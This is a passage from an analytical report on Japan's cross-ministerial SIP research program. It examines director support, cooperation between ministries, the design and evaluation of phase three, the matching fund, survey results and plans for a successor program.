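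The support a director received depended partly on whether they came from a company or a university. Companies often gave their own executives a full-time assistant, while professors struggled to find assistants or even an office. The 2019 panel doubted that a government program should rely on companies to pay for its staff. Some deputies supported the director by overseeing the whole theme or by delivering harsh criticism on the director's behalf. Others mainly spoke for their own field, which left the director to coordinate the theme.

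The management agencies held the research contracts, which caused disputes when a director's instructions conflicted with an agency's rules. The agencies were also unsure how much they should direct the work. The 2019 panel suggested that the agencies employ the directors in some form and provide dedicated staff for the full five years.

None of this would have given a director power over a ministry. The 2019 panel judged it practically impossible for directors to get the standards and regulations changed themselves, and said that even the Cabinet Office's theme staff needed someone more senior to step in. It proposed calling the regulating ministries before the Governing Board. It also noted that in energy, companies would hesitate to invest until the government changed its policy, however well the technology worked.

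Respondents to the 2021 survey were happier with the work on regulation. About 76 percent thought SIP's efforts were appropriate or rather appropriate, and 19 percent said they did not know. The survey had no question about how many rules had changed.

### Did the ministries work together?

There is a strong case that SIP improved cooperation. The 2019 system panel called better cooperation the program's greatest advantage, and many of the participants it consulted agreed. Ministries, companies and institutes found it easier to work together because the money belonged to the Cabinet Office, which had no stake in any one ministry's field. Regulators joined at the beginning and became more willing to relax or write rules. Researchers doing related work under different ministries had previously had little contact, and SIP let them build working relationships. The panel also thought that ministries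 had become less reluctant to cooperate in their own research programs.

Automated driving and the disaster-information system SIP4D are the best examples of cooperation between ministries, because neither could have worked through one ministry alone. Failing to cooperate also brought penalties. The OECD describes a theme that received a poor evaluation and had to change how it was run after the education and industry ministries kept separate teams.

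The OECD also sees a financial incentive for ministries to take part in SIP, since the program was funded by a 4 percent cut to all ministries' science and innovation budgets and joining let them recover some of the money. However, a ministry could also recover money by getting its existing projects into SIP. The OECD does not show that this happened, but the 2019 system panel found topics that one ministry could have handled alone.

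The OECD's assessment is valuable as a view from outside Japan, but it is not fully independent. It refers readers to the Cabinet Office's website for its information, and five of its criticisms come directly from the 2019 evaluation.

The evidence of cooperation is weaker for phase two. In February 2019 the theme panel wrote that cooperation was often a formality, limited to sharing information with the ministries concerned. It wanted SIP to choose topics that required ministries to work together. Two years later, the system panel recorded the problem as dealt with to some extent, because SIP now listed cooperation as a requirement and every theme's promoting committee included several ministries. But officials on the same committee can still limit their cooperation to exchanging information, as the theme panel had criticized.

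Staff changes made lasting cooperation harder. Officials at the Cabinet Office and the ministries usually changed posts every two or three years, so a five-year theme could easily outlast two sets of officials. The 2019 system panel found that those who had helped launch a theme were highly committed, while some of their successors knew little of the earlier work and showed less interest. Employees on loan to the Cabinet Office from companies also left after two years.

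The panel accepted that longer postings would be difficult and suggested formal handover documents, which the director would have to approve. SIP also began naming the responsible officials in its research plans, which the OECD says is unusual in Japan. Both measures made it easier to see who was responsible, but neither kept experienced officials in their jobs for longer.

### A view from outside the government

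Hideaki Shiroyama, a professor of public policy at the University of Tokyo, thinks the difficulty lies in SIP's basic design. He makes this argument in *Rebuilding the Science and Technology Policy System to Address Social Issues* (2024), written with Kishimoto, Suzuki and colleagues and published by the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research, an independent think tank. He compares SIP with Horizon Europe, the European Union's research program.

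The EU uses "missions", such as adapting to climate change, to connect research programs that its departments already run. The mission managers are senior officials from those departments, with deputies from the research department. Japan instead created a separate budget for SIP in the Cabinet Office and recruited program directors from industry and universities. This did not settle how SIP should fit with the research programs that the ministries continued to run.

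Shiroyama argues that giving the centre more power has limited effect. He wants ministries to share responsibility visibly, and the government to train officials to work across ministries and offer them careers that build that experience. Directors from outside would still need staff to help them. In his lecture *Implementation and Issues of Mission Oriented Innovation Policy in Japan* (2024), he calls the Japanese approach "formally top down" but questions whether it has the necessary skills. He also notes that many of the Cabinet Office officials supporting the directors are on loan from the ministries the directors are supposed to bring together.

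His account of automated driving explains why that theme's director could achieve more than others. From 2014 the government's IT strategy headquarters maintained a road map for automated driving, which ministries and companies revised together and which was coordinated with changes to traffic law. The director therefore did not have to win over each ministry alone, because a higher body had already brought them together. The energy theme's wireless-power project had no such arrangement in 2019, when the panel found that those running it had not even considered the necessary rules.

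Shiroyama offers no measurements to show that the EU's method produces better results, and he acknowledges that its outside mission boards play little part in daily management. His comparison explains SIP's difficulties more convincingly than it shows that Japan should copy Europe.

In the same volume, Makiko Matsuo, also of the University of Tokyo, asks who coordinates policy across the government when the Cabinet Office hands the management of a theme to an outside director. She notes that every additional ministry takes time and effort to coordinate, and recommends joint programs only where the benefits justify that effort. The 2019 system panel had similarly advised SIP to concentrate on work that no ministry could do well alone.

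## What did phase three change, and did it answer the criticisms?

The Cabinet Office took 16 months to prepare phase three, from the choice of candidate themes in December 2021 to the start of research in April 2023. In phase two, the Governing Board had gone from candidate themes to approved directors in five weeks. The new rules drew on earlier evaluations and complaints from participants, and the Cabinet Office set up a twelve-member panel to work out their details. Three of the members were from CSTI, and the chair was Akira Sudo, SIP's executive director, so people who ran the program had a large say in which criticisms it acted on.

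### From fifteen candidates to fourteen themes

Earlier panels had complained that research topics started from whatever technology was available. For phase three, the board started from Society 5.0, the government's vision of a society that uses digital technology to solve social problems. It then worked backwards to identify the fields where Japan would need new technology, shared systems or rules, and chose 15 candidate themes.

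In January and February 2022, the Cabinet Office asked outsiders what research these themes should contain. It received 971 proposals (*Selection of Program Director Candidates for the Next SIP*, 2022). Universities sent 384, companies 292, national research institutes and similar bodies 235, and trade and professional associations 60. Only 38 came from companies less than ten years old. Infrastructure maintenance attracted 217 proposals and the virtual economy just 12. National institutes sent 54 of the 80 proposals for the ocean theme, so the call brought in few newcomers to that theme. Outsiders could influence the research topics but not the list of candidate themes, which the board had already settled.

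In May 2022 the board chose a candidate director for each theme after a three-week call for applications. From June to December, the candidates led feasibility studies with the ministries and management agencies. They were to examine patents, markets and competing technologies, pick the topics likely to have the most impact, and write a draft plan. Both earlier system panels had asked for this kind of preparation.

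The studies did change some themes. The materials theme began as work on manufacturing processes and ended as a program to help materials start-ups grow. Its candidate director, Shosuke Kiba, ran a firm that invests in such companies. In January 2023 the board approved 14 themes. It dropped the theme on the safe use of AI and data and didn't explain why in its published timeline.

Participants disagreed about whether the studies were long enough. In the survey for the 2026 system evaluation, one wrote that the study had given them time to think through the budget, staffing and business plan. Another wrote that hiring a research firm took so long that only about half a year remained, which was too little. Across the themes, 20 to 30 percent of respondents still thought the planning period was inappropriate, according to the Cabinet Office.

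### How open was the second call for directors?

The Cabinet Office advertised all 14 director posts from 1 to 21 February 2023 rather than appointing the candidates automatically. The board chose the directors on 16 March after reading applications and holding interviews. The Cabinet Office's *How SIP Phase Three Was Prepared and How Its Program Directors Are Selected* (2023) lists four requirements, essentially the same as in 2022. Applicants needed a vision for the whole theme, knowledge of its technology and markets, the ability to explain the work to others and, in principle, five years' experience of managing large research projects.

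Anyone who met these requirements had three weeks to apply, but the existing candidates had a large advantage. They had already spent half a year studying the theme and had written the plan that the new director would carry out.

At least eight of the 14 themes had their 2022 candidate as director in 2025 or 2026. The Cabinet Office's plan for fiscal 2026 names Eizo Matsumoto for food, Ryozo Nagai for healthcare and Shinya Kuno for social inclusion. Its *Minutes of the 159th Governing Board Meeting* (2026) list Kiba and the directors for disaster response, infrastructure and the virtual economy. Its *Minutes of the 146th Governing Board Meeting* (2025) list the quantum director, Tetsuomi Sogawa.

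This continuity helped because a director who had done the feasibility study would know why each topic was included. But it also meant that the real competition for most of these posts probably took place in April 2022, before anyone had a plan to defend. The Cabinet Office's account of the second call does not give the number of applicants, so it is unclear whether the candidates had any rivals.

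### Help for directors, and conflicts of interest

In phase two, a director's own company could not hold a contract to support the director's work. Directors also had to tell the Governing Board about any contract that might involve a conflict of interest and justify it. The Cabinet Office acknowledged in December 2022 that this had made such contracts practically impossible.

Phase three allows these support contracts. A director must stay out of the review of any contract that might involve a conflict of interest, and a committee that includes lawyers checks that the others reviewed it properly. The need for clear rules was obvious in robotics, where the board's candidate in 2022, Yoshiyuki Sankai, was both a professor at the University of Tsukuba and chief executive of Cyberdyne, a robotics company. The new rules cover the award of contracts, but a director still writes the plan that determines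 what kinds of research SIP will pay for.

The Cabinet Office also tried to settle who was responsible for what, in direct response to disputes between directors and agencies in earlier phases. Directors and the office plan the work, while the management agencies carry it out and appoint project managers. Each theme has a written agreement on how to divide the tasks.

But directors remained part-time, and in 2026 the system panel was still asking for better incentives and support for them. One director wrote in the survey that SIP should require every research topic led by an academic to have a second leader responsible for putting the results to use.

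### XRL and reviews by users

Earlier phases measured progress mainly by technology readiness level, a scale of how close a technology is to regular use. Phase three's XRL indicators add scales for business, regulation, public acceptance and the people needed to run a service. *Implementing the XRL Indicators in SIP Phase Three* (Takaya and Kurino, 2023) traces XRL to design papers from fiscal 2021 that proposed a business scale alongside the technical one. Morimitsu Kurino, an economist at Keio University, was on the 2021 system panel.

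SIP aims to reach about level 7 on the technical and business scales. At that level, the costs should look manageable, and a company's business division should be ready to take over from its researchers. This gave directors a common endpoint, although it comes before a product goes on sale.

The scales have been hard to apply. In the 2026 survey, one respondent said that partners in the same project understood the levels differently, and asked for detailed definitions and examples. Without a shared understanding, a 7 in one theme may not mean the same as a 7 in another. The panel wanted the themes to get more help and a reminder that XRL was a tool for planning, not for grading them.

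In phase three, prospective users were also asked to judge whether a planned product or service would suit them, arrive in time and find a market. The Cabinet Office scheduled these user reviews for fiscal 2025, alongside peer reviews of the previous three years' work. A stage-gate committee then used both to decide whether each topic should continue. The reviewers were outsiders, but people responsible for the program chose them. According to the Cabinet Office, the management agencies recommended the reviewers and the Governing Board appointed them.

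The social inclusion theme shows how a user review could help. User reviewers questioned whether its services would survive after SIP, and the evaluation committee then told the theme's team to test early whether customers would pay. But between 40 and 50 percent of survey respondents were critical of user reviews, and about 30 percent were critical of how SIP ran the stage gates.

### The matching fund

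The 2019 system panel had suggested that companies pay half the cost of topics close to practical use, starting midway through a phase. It advised caution on social problems where the government should take the lead, and it did not want the rule to fill SIP with short-term projects. SIP adopted the idea for the later years of phase two, and the Governing Board decided topic by topic where to apply it.

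The Cabinet Office's 2021 panel considered it too early to judge the results, but opposed making companies pay half the cost of every topic. Industry representatives agreed in principle that companies should pay where they stood to profit. In April 2022, the Fiscal System Council, which advises the finance minister, said that SIP had not used the rule enough and should extend it. Participants in SIP's discussions warned that this would push companies towards work they were already doing, when public money should support longer-term research.

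Phase three's rule was a compromise. The half share became a requirement for each theme as a whole rather than each topic, so a director could balance a commercial project against one with no obvious buyer. The requirement applied mainly to work that had passed the stage gate and that companies were expected to use. Companies could also count spending on business development, rules, public acceptance and training toward the half share.

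In 2026, about 90 percent of respondents approved of how companies contributed to the themes, but 40 to 50 percent objected to the matching requirement or its design, even though the rule had become more flexible. More than half of the management agencies, which handle the paperwork, were critical of it. The 2026 panel said the procedures were too complicated and proposed a review of the system, with better incentives for companies.

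### The grades of 2025 and 2026

Phase three introduced a fixed grading scale. Themes could score up to 160 points, and a score of 96 to 127 earned an A in both February 2025 and February 2026. A theme's grade therefore no longer depended on the average of the others, as it had in phase two.

| Grade | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S | Circular economy | Ocean security |
| A+ | Healthcare, ocean security, disaster response | Healthcare, circular economy, robotics, materials |
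| A | Nine themes | Nine themes |
| A- | Robotics | None |

The circular economy theme received its S grade in 2025 for guidelines that helped companies prepare for proposed European rules on scrapped cars, and for showing that recycled plastic could be used in car parts. The evaluation committee criticised other themes' peer reviews. According to the Cabinet Office, some reviewers scored projects on their hopes for the project or its director instead of on the project's progress.

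The committee singled out robotics for this, as it had the year before. It could not see how the theme's vision led to its research topics and targets, and gave the theme an A-. A year later robotics received an A+, a rise of more than 32 points, although the committee repeated its complaint about the peer review almost word for word. The 2026 evaluation covered three years' work and also used user reviews, which may explain some of the rise. But the committee said little in its published comments about what had improved, and it was still asking the theme to revise its plan in response to advances in AI robotics.

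The S for ocean security is also hard to interpret. The committee praised progress towards mining and refining rare-earth mud, but said it could not evaluate the theme accurately because some technical information was secret. It also recommended that SIP continue only some of the work, because of the cost and the links to national security.

The Cabinet Office reported that the mid-term stage gates led themes to stop topics with no prospect of use and move others to different funding programs. For example, the food theme transferred its work on food analysis to BRIDGE after the committee asked whether that work belonged in SIP. As in phase two, the published results do not give the number of topics stopped.

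Better preparation had not solved some old problems, including scattered topics and overlap with other programs. In the virtual economy theme, research topics were still proceeding separately, and the committee could not yet see a strong need for the technology. The infrastructure theme covered too wide a field. In quantum technology, so many government programs were running that SIP's role had become unclear. Many planned products and services across the program still had no strategy for wider use after SIP.

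### What the March 2026 evaluation found

The system panel's March 2026 report shows high approval for almost every part of phase three, but its main chart leaves out everyone who answered "don't know". The Cabinet Office also published the number of answers, so readers can add those respondents back.

| Subject | Approval among those with a view | Approval counting "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Relations with ministries | 93% | 76% |
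| Management arrangements | 91% | 80% |
| XRL | 87% | 80% |
| Working groups on social implementation and data sharing | 82% | 54% |
| Evaluation | 79% | 73% |
| Matching fund | 66% | 55% |

The difference is greatest for the working groups, which were meant to help themes share data and put results to use. A third of those who answered the question had no view. This may be because they knew little about the groups, as some participants said that nobody had told them what the groups discussed or achieved. If many of the people the groups should help don't know about them, the groups cannot be doing their job well, even if those who do know them are satisfied.

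The figures for ministries need particular care because only 11 of the 166 respondents were ministry officials, a much smaller share than in 2021. The largest group was the 56 research leaders, who may see little of the negotiations between ministries.

The 2021 percentages include "don't know" answers and the 2026 chart excludes them, so comparing the two directly is misleading. With "don't know" included in both years, 32 percent of respondents criticised the half-and-half matching fund in 2021 and 29 percent criticised the matching fund in 2026. Criticism of evaluation rose from 17 to 20 percent on the same basis. The 2026 chart shows 34 percent for the matching fund because it counts only respondents with a view. The questions also differed between the surveys, so neither change is strong evidence of a trend.

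### Which proposals would continue the reforms?

The 2026 panel wanted to keep feasibility studies and use them to get ministries' agreement earlier. Phase-three plans already described each ministry's role, but one respondent said that working out cooperation after a phase had begun was far too late. The panel proposed that ministries and SIP agree during the study on how a theme fitted with the ministries' own programs. It also wanted to change the promoting committees to give ministries a larger part. These steps would build on phase three but would still not give directors any authority over a ministry.

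The proposals on evaluation would change SIP more, because grades had affected budgets every year since phase one. Phase three had already moved away from this by guaranteeing each theme a basic budget until the mid-term review, with extra money each year for good results. The 2026 panel proposed fixing budgets completely until mid-term and then allowing much larger changes.

The panel contradicted itself about what would happen in the other years. In its detailed discussion, it wrote that a support team would follow the work and give advice in place of yearly theme evaluations. In its summary of proposals, it kept the evaluations but limited them to progress checks and advice. Either version would reduce the paperwork, which was a serious complaint. One respondent said themes had to prepare large amounts of evaluation material after less than two years of actual research. But if the yearly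 evaluations disappeared, the public could lose its only regular account of how each theme was doing, and a weak theme could keep its full budget for longer.

Phase three was designed to keep research topics in place until the mid-term review. The panel instead wanted directors to be able to add topics or change direction when circumstances changed. This freedom makes sense in a field such as AI, but it would also weaken the discipline that the feasibility studies were supposed to impose.

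The panel also proposed projects of three to five years instead of the usual five. Only about 20 percent of respondents with a view objected to the current length, and most of those wanted two or three years. Shorter projects would suit fast-moving technology, but they could also revive the phase-one complaint that SIP's deadlines discouraged difficult research.

Directors would serve a term of at most five years, renewable once, and time spent running similar government programs would count towards the limit. A successful director could still lead themes in two phases. The panel hoped to train replacements by appointing younger researchers as directors' assistants.

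### Plans for a successor

The government has acted on at least one proposal. The panel called for a shared data system across SIP, and in June 2026 the Governing Board set aside another 270 million yen for work that included improving data sharing between themes, according to the Cabinet Office.

In July the board set up a panel to plan the next SIP. The panel has four academics, four people from industry, four CSTI members and an academic based abroad, according to the Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the 168th Governing Board Meeting* (2026). It will recommend research fields and consider how SIP should define practical use, distribute its limited budget and hand over results when a phase ends, so most of the March proposals were still undecided.

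The planners must also consider the government's 17 strategic fields for economic growth and its national security policy. The Cabinet Office's *Seventh Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan* emphasizes both security and commercial use. At the July meeting, one board member asked the panel to consider whether SIP's research was leading to real business, and where in a supply chain Japanese companies could win.

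The Cabinet Office scheduled three panel meetings between September and November 2026, and the board is due to choose candidate themes in December. If preparations take as long as they did for phase three, research would begin in April 2028, just as phase three's five years end.
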